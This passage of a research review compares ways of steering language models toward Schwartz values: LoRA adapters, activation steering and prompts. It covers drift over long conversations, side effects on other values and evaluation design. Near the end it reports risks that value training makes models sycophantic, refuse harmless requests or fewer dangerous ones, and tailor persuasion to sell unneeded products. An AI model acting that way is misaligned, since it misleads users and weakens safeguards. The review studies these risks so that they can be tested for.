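Conformity failed on all three models, although the adapters had clearly lowered its survey ratings, by 2.32 points on Falcon, 1.88 on Llama and 3.13 on Qwen. The drop on Qwen was well above that model's average, so someone who looked only at the survey would count it among the successes.

Du and colleagues use the term "value-action gap" for a difference between the values a model claims and how it behaves. They found that most of the models they tested chose actions that matched their preferred values. But the prompt asked for a value first and then for an action based on it, so this result mainly shows that the models can follow that instruction. The conformity adapters are better evidence about the gap because the ratings and the verdicts come from separate tasks.

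Nie and colleagues suspect that the wording of the training statements is the cause. They counted action words, such as "choose" and "pursue", and restraint words, such as "follow" and "obey". They found that 74.5% of the conformity statements contained a restraint word and 20% contained an action word. At least half of the statements for openness to change, self-enhancement and self-transcendence contained an action word.

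They then had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements to describe actions, and rewrite the statements for three other values to sound more static. For instance, a statement that setting one's own goals in education motivates one to excel became a statement that clear personal goals are important for motivation. New adapters trained on the rewritten statements gave these gains:

| Value and new wording | Falcon, before and after | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
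|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, more active | −3.58%, 3.55% | −2.39%, 2.81% | −3.04%, 2.03% |
| Benevolence, more static | 3.48%, −0.57% | 9.04%, 1.32% | 13.98%, 10.36% |
| Universalism, more static | 3.62%, −0.22% | 8.17%, 2.16% | 14.55%, −11.76% |

Static wording also reduced the gain for self-direction, on Qwen from 8.72% to 0.33%. Developers who train on statements should therefore describe what a person does, not only what the person respects or accepts.

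Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Even with active statements, the gains for conformity are small. Security belongs to the same higher-order group as conformity, and 56% of that group's statements contain a restraint word, yet security had the largest gain on Qwen. The word counts are also partly circular, since the list of restraint words includes "conformity", "tradition" and "security". Rewriting the statements may also have changed their content, because a statement about choosing to organise others around a rule has some self-direction in it.

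### Choices in text adventures

Nie and colleagues also tested the achievement and power adapters on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which the player picks one of several actions in each scene. The benchmark records the player's points, harmful acts and attempts to gain power. Its standard prompt tells the model to complete as many achievements as possible and maximise its points.

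Compared with the control adapter, lowering achievement reduced the game score on all three models, by 7.30 on Qwen, 3.08 on Llama and 9.55 on Falcon. It also slightly reduced total ethical violations. Lowering power had no consistent effect. The game score rose by 6.64 on Qwen and fell on the other two models, while the measure of power-seeking did not change on Qwen, rose by 5.45 on Llama and fell by 1.69 on Falcon.

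Nie and colleagues' explanation is that the survey statements about power describe legitimate influence, wealth and recognition, whereas the games record harmful ways of gaining power. An adapter can therefore transfer to a task that defines a value as the survey does, but fail on one that uses the same word for something else. The achievement result has another possible explanation, because a model that plays worse would also score fewer points. The control adapter rules out a general effect of survey training, but not the possibility that this adapter made the model worse at playing.

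### A prompt that pushes the other way

The achievement result comes closest to testing adapters against opposition. The adapter was trained to give achievement a low rating, and it still had some effect even though the game's prompt required achievement. But a fixed instruction to score points is much milder opposition than a user who argues for a conflicting value.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) test activation steering more directly in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, using a method called ConVA. For each Schwartz value, they write pairs of texts that differ in the value but share as much of the setting as possible. Matching the setting matters because an early version of their data for security contained many words such as "digital" and "financial", so the direction they found partly represented those topics. They then train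 a small classifier to recognise the value in the model's activations, e. The classifier computes a score, s = w·e + b, and converts it into a probability.

During generation, ConVA moves the activations just far enough for this probability to reach a chosen threshold P₀. The size of the push is

ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − s) / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If the probability is already high enough, there is no push. A separate value detector, the gate, also switches the method off when the prompt has nothing to do with the value.

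The steering automatically gets stronger when a prompt opposes the value more strongly. Suppose P₀ is 0.9, so that the logarithm is 2.2, and ‖w‖ is 2. If an ordinary prompt gives a score of 1, the push is 0.6. If a prompt against the value lowers the score to −3, the push rises to 2.6.

Jin and colleagues told Llama-2-7b-chat to play a person who violates a value, then applied ConVA to steer it toward that value. GPT-4o judged the answers to 100 open-ended questions per value. ConVA worked about as well as it did without the hostile instruction, and slightly better when the prompt supported the value. In ordinary use, three human readers judged that between 79% and 87% of ConVA's answers prioritised the target value, compared with 30% to 43% for prompting alone.

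Adapters do not have this kind of feedback. The correction that LoRA adds to a layer, (α/r)BAx, changes with the input x, but nothing in it measures how far the answer is from the target. If a hostile prompt moves the activations a long way, the correction may grow, shrink or point in an unhelpful direction, depending on the adapter's training data. ConVA's success is therefore weak evidence that an adapter would resist the same prompt. It does suggest testing an adapter for ordinary requests together with a gated push for answers that still miss the target.

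Arguments can sway a model more than instructions do. Du and colleagues had a second copy of each model argue against the first copy's answer for nine rounds. Llama-3-8B changed 91.9% of its decisions after a single round. Random variation explains only a small part of this, since its answers varied in 29.3% of scenarios over ten repetitions without any argument. Mistral-7B was the most likely to keep its decision through every round. A value adapter on Llama-3-8B would have to overcome that model's tendency to change its decisions when challenged, and Du and colleagues did not test one.

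### A user who keeps pushing for ten turns

The most detailed study of value steering in long conversations does not use adapters either. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had one language model, acting as the assistant, discuss a decision between two opposed values with another model playing the user. Five scenarios set self-direction against security, for example in the choice of whether to leave a stable job for one with more freedom. Another five set universalism against power, for example in the choice of whether to spend a limited budget on one's own department or the whole organisation.

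The assistants were Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, and each conversation lasted ten turns. The assistant and the user could push for the same value or for opposite ones, and some conversations had no steering or only a user who pushed. Liscio and colleagues compared four ways of steering the assistant:

- an instruction at the start of the conversation
- the same instruction with reminders, which the system adds when a judge detects that the assistant is drifting
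- ordinary activation steering at a fixed strength
- activation steering that weakens when the activations already point the right way

With every combination of model, scenario, condition and method, this makes 570 set-ups, and they ran each one five times.

They measured values with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations after each answer and scores all ten Schwartz values. The main quantity is

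A_t = z_a − z_b

where z_a and z_b are the standardised scores of the two competing values at turn t. A positive number means that the answer leans towards value a. In the results below, a is always the value that the unsteered models favoured, which was universalism in one set of scenarios and self-direction in the other.

When the assistant and the user pushed in opposite directions, the conversation leaned on average towards the model's favoured value in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the assistant or the user was arguing for that value. Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's original bias usually decides which side wins. But their count uses only the sign of the average, so steering that halves a strong preference for self-direction without reversing it counts as a complete failure.

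The averages also hide large changes within conversations. In one condition, an instruction told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. A was 2.10 at the first turn and between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn onwards. The steering appeared to work because the average was positive, but a large part of that average came from the first answer. Part of the fall after the first turn is unrelated to the instruction. The user began to argue only after the first message, which was the same in every condition, and Qwen's score also fell in conversations without steering.

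Prompting and activation steering failed in different ways. The table covers conversations in which both the assistant and the user pushed for security, against the models' own preference. Positive drift means the answers moved back towards self-direction between the first and last turns. A language model rated coherence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Drift, prompt | Coherence, prompt | Drift, activation steering | Coherence, activation steering |
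|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | −0.09 | 78.5 | −0.06 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.25 | 92.8 | −0.48 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.89 | 92.9 | −0.14 | 79.3 |

Both Llama models stayed fluent with prompting but drifted back, even though nobody in the conversation was arguing for self-direction. With activation steering, the scores held, but the two smaller models' text broke down into repetition. A model that repeats itself may well have a steady value score, so some of this stability could be worthless. Repetition does not explain all of it, because the steered Llama models also showed no drift back towards universalism when both sides pushed for power, and their coherence was 84.8 and 91.7.

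The adaptive versions helped only a little. Reminders did no better than a single instruction in the security scenarios, and adjustable activation steering delayed the breakdown but didn't prevent it. That steering's strength can fall below the chosen setting but never rise above it, whereas ConVA steers more strongly as opposition increases. This may partly explain why Jin and colleagues report more success, though they tested single answers, not long conversations.

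Liscio and colleagues did not check the probe against human judgements, and they trained it on separate texts rather than conversations. Its scores for power were especially poor, and on Qwen their rank correlation with the labelled values was only 0.24. The results for universalism and power are therefore less certain than those for self-direction and security. A language model also played the user, and real users may be more or less persuasive.

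### Adapters over many turns

A brief search found no test of value or persona adapters over many turns, although one may exist. The nearest lead is a 2025 paper by Abdulhai and colleagues, which Liscio and colleagues cite, on using multi-turn reinforcement learning to simulate human personas consistently.

An adapter's effect may last longer than a prompt's because the adapter acts on every token, whereas an instruction at the start becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. But most value adapters are trained on single exchanges, which don't include the user objections and earlier model answers that accumulate over several turns. The base model's bias may also return, since the adapter adds to the original weights without replacing them.

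Unsteered models change over long conversations too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a study by Li and colleagues in which Llama-2-70B drifted from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked how close the activations of three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, stayed to those of their usual assistant persona. All three drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Drift depends on the subject as well as the length, so a test that covers only career advice could miss it.

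A good experiment could reuse the scenarios and simulated users of Liscio and colleagues, with more scenarios and longer conversations. It should compare four versions of one base model: unsteered, with a strong prompt, with value adapters, and with both adapters and prompt. Each version should talk with a user who agrees, one who disagrees and one who takes no side. The neutral user would help separate the effect of conversation length from that of opposition. Researchers should also steer towards each of the two values in turn, because success in the direction the model already favours is weak evidence that the steering works.

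An adapter changes the model's activations, so a probe trained on the base model could give misleading value scores. Researchers can avoid this by switching off the adapter and applying the probe as the base model reads the finished conversation. They should also have people rate a sample of early and late answers without knowing which turn or method produced each one. They should report each value separately, because they cannot tell from a difference such as A_t whether security rose or self-direction fell.

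*SPASM* (2026) offers a useful second measure. It asks a simulated persona the same questions before the conversation and at several points during it, then calculates how much the meaning of the answers has changed. For value adapters, the questions could be requests for advice on a fixed dilemma. It would be best to ask them in a copy of the conversation so that they cannot influence later turns.

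If a model steered toward security still favours it at turn ten, the adapter may be responsible, or the model may just be staying consistent with its nine earlier answers that favoured security. Researchers could separate these effects by replacing the earlier answers with ones from the unsteered model and generating the tenth again with the adapter still active. Any remaining shift toward security should then come from the adapter alone.

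### Whether an adapter fixes the profile

Liscio and colleagues object to training for a more basic reason. Fine-tuning on value data fixes a profile before the conversation begins, but people's priorities differ between situations and can change as they talk. This is partly why they study prompts and activation steering, which an operator can alter at any time.

The objection applies to the adapters of Nie and colleagues if one of them becomes a permanent part of the model. An adapter that lowers security will lower it for every user and every question. The objection applies much less to Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, which chooses two adapters for each question, or to V-RoLoRA, which takes the whole target vector as input. In both, training fixes the list of values and the model's response to each, but not the profile, so a system could select adapters again or compute a new mixture before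 every answer.

This reply is sound in principle, but V-RoLoRA did worse than prompting on combinations missing from its training data, and a profile that changes during a conversation could easily produce one. The earlier answers also stay in the conversation after a switch and may pull later ones towards the old profile. To save time, language models usually store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and those results would still reflect the old mixture unless the system recomputed them. None of the adapter studies described here tested a change of target during a conversation.

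The system also needs a rule for when the target should change. If the profile describes the user, the user's objections may be the best evidence that it is wrong, and the answers should change in response. If the purpose is to present a contrasting view, as in a tool for practising debate, the model should keep presenting that view when the user objects. A developer has to choose the rule before measuring drift, because the same change in the answers is a success in one case and a failure in the other.

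## Other values and abilities that change along with the target

An adapter can steer a model toward its target value and still change the model in unintended ways. An adapter trained for security, for example, might also make answers more conformist, less open to new ideas or less accurate. Because values are related to one another, any method that steers one is likely to change some others.

### Why training one value moves others

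Values can share representations in the model's activations, so steering toward one can also change another. This is easiest to see with activation steering. If d₁ and d₂ are directions of length 1 that represent two values, and the angle between them is θ, moving the activations a distance s along d₁ also moves them s × cos θ along d₂. For example, if the security direction has a cosine of 0.5 with conformity and −0.5 with stimulation, moving 4 units toward security also moves the activations 2 units toward conformity and 2 units away from stimulation. An adapter changes activations less uniformly, but training that strengthens features common to security and conformity should raise both.

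Opposed values would affect each other even in a model that represented each one separately, because a single answer often can't serve both. For example, advice to stage the stunt show over the bay can't also protect the seagrass. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on such links so that two targets can influence more than two values. They expect each target to move an answer toward neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and away from opposing ones. This helps if the person also ranks the neighbouring values highly, but a person's profile may not follow the circle.

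The training data can also teach things unrelated to the target. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B as a rewriter, agreement between the original and the rewritten text fell from 0.42 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model probably learned to write a different answer, since the examples in their dataset contain different answers. Developers can prevent this kind of change more easily than the others, because they control the data.

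### Training 49 values one at a time

The most extensive evidence on how training a model on one value affects others comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured the effects on 66 values. The values come from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They are narrower than Schwartz's, and include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding unnecessary padding, and refusing to help people get around constitutional limits on power.

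The four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained each of them in two ways:

- For DPO, they took 4,000 pairs of answers per value from six existing preference datasets, choosing pairs in which one answer clearly fits the value better. Before this, they taught the models to follow instructions with 19,748 examples that had no bearing on any of the 66 values.
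- For SFT, they used 5,000 synthetic examples per value. Another language model wrote the answers under an instruction to put that value above everything else.

The test consists of 11,188 scenarios in which two of the values call for different actions. A language model scores how well each response fits a value, and the average over all scenarios involving that value is the model's adherence to it, from 0 to 1. If a is the adherence before training and a′ the adherence afterwards, the generalization score G is

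G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a) / a if adherence falls

A positive G is the share of the remaining gap that training closed, and a negative G is the share of existing adherence that the model lost. Suppose a developer trains a model to give honest feedback, and before training the model's adherence to respect for users' autonomy was 0.6. If it rises to 0.7, training has closed 0.1 of a 0.4 gap, so G is 0.25. If it falls to 0.45, the model has lost 0.15 of 0.6, so G is −0.25. The two scores are the same size even though the fall is 1.5 times the rise, so a report should also give the raw change in adherence.

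On average, training closed between 26% and 42% of the gap for the target value, depending on the model and method. Other values changed less, but still considerably. For Qwen-3-8B trained with DPO, adherence changed by an average of 0.17 for the target value and 0.10 for the others, apparently counting increases and decreases alike.

The largest loss on that model had a score of −0.79. The largest fall in adherence itself was 0.70, and the lowest score under an older formula, which divides by 1 − a even when adherence falls, was −6.20. All three figures fit a single case in which adherence fell from about 0.89 to 0.19. In that case, the model nearly always acted on a value before training, but after training on 4,000 pairs about a different value, it acted against the first one in most conflicts.

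The list of values suggests where steering toward one value is likely to strongly raise or lower another. Giving honest feedback on creative work should increase along with telling people uncomfortable truths, since an answer can hardly do one without the other. Avoiding needless hedging may well conflict with acknowledging uncertainty, and refusing less often over unlikely harms may conflict with caution in unfamiliar situations.

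The test probably creates some of the losses. Each scenario makes two values compete, so a response that moves toward one will usually move away from the other. A model that becomes franker will score lower on values that compete with frankness, even if it still follows them when nothing conflicts. A negative score therefore shows that the model gives a value lower priority, though it may still be able to express that value.

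Liu and colleagues do not state whether they trained LoRA adapters or all the weights. Their learning rates, 0.00001 for SFT and 0.000005 for DPO, are more typical of full fine-tuning. Shared representations and mixed training data would affect an adapter too, so the warning still applies, but the effects may differ in size. An adapter's low rank might limit side effects, or it might force several values to change through the same few directions. Comparing an adapter with full fine-tuning on the same data would settle this.

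### Predicting side effects before training

Measuring every effect by training takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues looked for a less demanding way to predict which values would change together. As in activation steering, they computed a vector for each value from answers the base model wrote when told to follow or oppose that value. They then compared the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors with the measured effects.

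The best methods based on activations reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.05 for similarity between the values' written descriptions. The definitions of two values are therefore almost no help in predicting whether training one will change the other. Computing the vectors from the DPO training pairs hardly improved the prediction, so a developer can predict these effects before collecting any training data.

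A correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. Similarity can therefore help a developer decide which values to test first, but not which to leave untested. It is also the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect warmth more than training on warmth affects honesty. According to Liu and colleagues, no such symmetric measure could reach a correlation above 0.89. By a rough calculation, this corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.6 between the effects in the two directions, so developers should test both.

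The pattern of effects was similar across models trained by the same method, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between any two. Between DPO and SFT the correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69, even on the same base model. The choice of method and data mattered more than the choice of model, which supports the idea that some side effects come from the data. Each DPO pair was assigned to a single value even if it also fitted others, so the pairs may have carried several values at once. The SFT answers came from a model told to let one value override all the rest. SFT also started from models without instruction training, so learning to behave like an assistant may have shifted many values in the same way, whatever the target.

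Models also tended to hold on to several values better under pressure when the values had similar vectors. Liu and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted into the conversation an answer that violated the set, added the user message "Tell me more", and checked whether the model went back to its trained values. Models did so more often when the vectors in their set were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation with the similarity of the values' descriptions was only 0.12, which could easily be chance. If this holds for Schwartz's values, an adapter for security and conformity should resist pressure better than one for security and stimulation.

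### Causal links among values

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, predict side effects from a graph of arrows between values. They built one graph for Gemma-2B-IT and another for Llama3-8B-IT, in three steps:

1. Give the model 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, plus an empty role. Combine each role with 25 internal changes.
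2. For each of the resulting 2,525 combinations, score the model's answers to questions about 17 values.
3. Run the Peter-Clark algorithm on the scores. It removes the link between two values if their correlation disappears once other values are held constant, then gives the remaining links a direction where the pattern of correlations allows.

Kang and colleagues made the internal changes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a layer's activations into many separate features. They multiplied one feature at a time by 100 at the words "your values" in the prompt.

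If the graph is right, changing a value should also change the values its arrows lead to, but no others. For comparison, GPT-4o drew a graph based on Schwartz's theory. The table shows how often values changed in tests with new roles and questions.

| Model and steering | Mined graph, predicted to change | Mined graph, predicted to stay | Schwartz-based graph, predicted to change | Schwartz-based graph, predicted to stay |
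|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The mined graphs have some predictive power, though about half of the values they predicted would stay the same also changed. The Schwartz-based graph did worse than guessing, since the values it marked as affected changed less often than the rest in all four tests.

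This is weaker evidence against Schwartz's theory than it may seem. The theory describes which values are compatible and which conflict, not which cause which, so GPT-4o had to supply the causal directions. Several of the 17 values, such as resilience and social cynicism, are also not among Schwartz's ten. But Liu and colleagues found something similar for training. Groups of values based on activations matched the measured training effects better than categories based on theories of human values did, scoring 2.61 compared with 1.62, where 0 is the level of random groups. With DPO on the larger Olmo model, however, the two scores were nearly equal.

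Narrower steering had fewer side effects. On average, a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on Gemma and 7.7 on Llama, while a single feature changed 4.3 on Gemma and 4.2 on Llama. These counts include changes of any size in either direction, so they do not show whether a feature also had a weaker effect on its target than a role did.

Calling the graph "causal" also overstates what the method can establish. A role such as a young adventurer could both raise interest in novelty and lower caution, without either value influencing the other. Kang and colleagues did not train the models to change their values, so an adapter may produce different links. Like the similarity scores, such a graph could still help a developer choose which values to check first.

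### Value drift after training on neutral subjects

A model's values can change even when the training data has nothing to do with them. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models of different sizes on mathematics, medicine and law, and found that the models' values shifted, which they call value drift. To measure it, they had each model generate 20 answers to each of 60 questions on topics including individualism, tradition, self-expression and gender roles. GPT-4o compared every answer with a fixed reference answer and decided, for example, which was more individualistic. A model's position on each dimension is the share of comparisons its answers won.

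In a separate experiment, full fine-tuning on mathematics problems produced a drift of 0.119 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.077 on Qwen3-8B. Drift is probably the average change in this share, so these figures would be changes of about 12 and 8 percentage points.

Chen and colleagues blame hidden biases in the training data. That is plausible for law or medicine, but mathematics problems seem unlikely to contain biases about gender roles. Fine-tuning may instead weaken the model's earlier alignment training, or change its style in a way that GPT-4o associates with certain values. Some drift could also be sampling noise. Comparing two runs of the model before fine-tuning would show how much.

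To reduce the drift, the system searches for a set of values to build into the training data. It proposes several value vectors and generates training data to fit each one. It then briefly trains a copy of the model on each dataset and scores the copy on mathematics accuracy and low drift. The next proposals move toward the vectors that scored best. This cut the drift by 35% on the smaller model and 43% on the larger one, with almost the same mathematics scores as ordinary fine-tuning. Because the search selects directly for low drift, the improvement should be checked with a different test of values.

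If a value drops after training a value adapter, the target may not be the cause. A control adapter like the one Nie and colleagues trained is a good way to check.

### A frozen model with a separate rewriter

VISA, Chen and colleagues' rewriting system, never trains the model that supplies the facts, so that model does not drift. The rewriter is a separate copy of Qwen3-4B whose first stage of training changed all of its weights, so it is not an adapter in the sense used here. The operator therefore has to run another model with 4 billion parameters and wait for it to write a second text.

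The rewriter's GRPO training rewards it for keeping the content as well as for matching the target values. The content reward checks whether the original and the rewritten text entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. Checking both directions helps detect facts the rewriter invented, which do not follow from the original, and facts it dropped, which do not follow from the rewritten text. The table compares the trained rewriter with models that received only a prompt.

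| Rewriter | Consistency with the original | Value similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.234 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 0.873 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple prompt | 0.841 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning before rewriting | 0.651 | 0.75 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, simple prompt | 0.613 | 0.75 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, detailed rules | 0.493 | 0.76 |

The trained rewriter preserves content best, slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini. Gemini-3-Pro matches the target values more closely but changes much more of the content. In one example, GPT-4o's rewrite of advice on setting priorities added collective well-being and sustainable practices, which the original did not mention. That rewrite had a consistency score of 0.03, compared with 0.87 for the trained rewriter's version.

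Training improved content preservation far more than similarity to the target values, which rose by only 0.03. A rewriter that returned every text unchanged would have almost perfect consistency. It might also have fairly high value similarity, because more than half of the value scores in the dataset are typically the same in the source and the target. Chen and colleagues do not report this baseline, so it is unclear how much steering the 0.71 represents. People preferred the trained rewriter's answers in 57% of comparisons with other models, which suggests that it does more than copy.

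The consistency figures are also uncertain. In a second comparison, the same kind of model scored 0.512 before training and 0.760 after it, so the gain was less than half as large as in the first. The training rewards also measure nearly the same things as the test, which favours the trained rewriter over models that were only prompted.

A rewrite can be consistent with the original answer and still be false, because a faithful rewriter repeats the frozen model's factual mistakes. The rewriter also has little freedom to change the advice to fit the target values. Its instructions allow it to present buying a stock as ambitious or as prudent, but not to recommend bonds instead. The frozen model's own values therefore still determine what the answer recommends.

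### Checks after training

Developers should measure every value in their list before and after training, even those that seem irrelevant to the test questions. They should repeat the test for common combinations of adapters, since two adapters together may have side effects that neither has alone. If a value changes when it shouldn't, they can add training examples that keep it at its usual level, as Nie and colleagues did for their non-target values.

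Factual accuracy needs its own test, because a change in values can affect it without any obvious sign. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026, in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and substantially raised their error rates. They also cite Arora and colleagues, who found that training on various beneficial values made models more validating and sycophantic. An adapter for benevolence could easily have the same effect. A standard knowledge test may miss it, so some questions should include a user who states a false belief and hopes the model will agree. Logical quality fell in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, which suggests that steering can also weaken reasoning.

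Value training may also change which requests a model refuses. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when users do not intend it. In Chen and colleagues' guide for human annotators, refusing dangerous requests is a typical sign of the value of security. If training labels follow the same rule, an adapter that lowers security may make the model refuse less often, and one that raises it may make the model refuse harmless requests.

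Liu and colleagues' results cannot show how large this risk is for the most dangerous requests, because the study excluded values whose opposite a model would refuse to demonstrate, such as not helping with biological weapons. A developer should therefore test each adapter on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound similar, and compare its refusal rates with the base model's.

Value steering may also make a model more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect people to find answers that match their own values more convincing, though they did not measure this. A company that knows a customer values security could present an unnecessary insurance policy as protection for the family, and sell the same policy to someone else as a mark of success. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that no change to the method can remove this risk, because a model that can fit its advice to a person's values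 can use the same ability to persuade them. They recommend telling users when an answer is tailored to their values and asking for consent, which users can later withdraw, whether the value profile comes from a questionnaire or from their behaviour.

A randomised experiment could measure the effect by giving half of the participants advice written for their own value profile and the other half advice written for somebody else's, with the same facts and recommendation. Some of the recommendations should be bad. If people accept bad advice more often when it matches their values, the developer has evidence of a real danger. The developer can then repeat the experiment with a notice that the answer is tailored, to see whether disclosure helps.
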